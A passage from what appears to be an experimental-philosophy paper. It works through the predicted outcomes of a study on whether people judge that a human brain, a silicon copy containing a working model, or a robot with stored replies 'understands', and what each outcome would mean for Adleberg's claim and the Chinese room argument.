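The two groups judging Tom would test Adleberg's claim most cleanly. Everyone already knows that Tom has a brain, so an account of his neurons is no reason to think he understands less. If reading that account made people less willing to say he understood, the style of the description would be the likely cause. If the account of the working model also made people more doubtful about the silicon copy, style would probably be the cause there too.

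But if only the list of stored replies made people more doubtful, they would be responding to what the description revealed. Someone who holds the model-based account would think their doubt justified, while someone who holds a pure ability-based account would think it mistaken. The results would count even more strongly against Adleberg's claim if describing the working model made people more willing to say the robot understood than giving them no description.

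If changing the material affected answers about feeling but not about understanding, people would be treating understanding much as Huebner's participants treated belief. It would then be harder to argue that the Chinese room seems not to understand because it seems not to be conscious. If people were less willing to attribute both feeling and understanding to the silicon copy, they might think that understanding needs living cells, or that it needs feeling and silicon can't feel. A follow-up could tell participants that the silicon copy has feelings and see whether they still doubted that it understood.

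If none of the changes made a difference, either these influences are weak or people didn't read the story carefully. Comprehension questions would help tell which.

Suppose nearly all of the 100 people who read that a silicon copy contained the working model said that it understood. That would be good evidence that English speakers are willing to use the word "understand" for a machine that fits the story. To find out whether any real machine fits it, engineers would have to look for the working model, as researchers looked for the board inside the Othello network.
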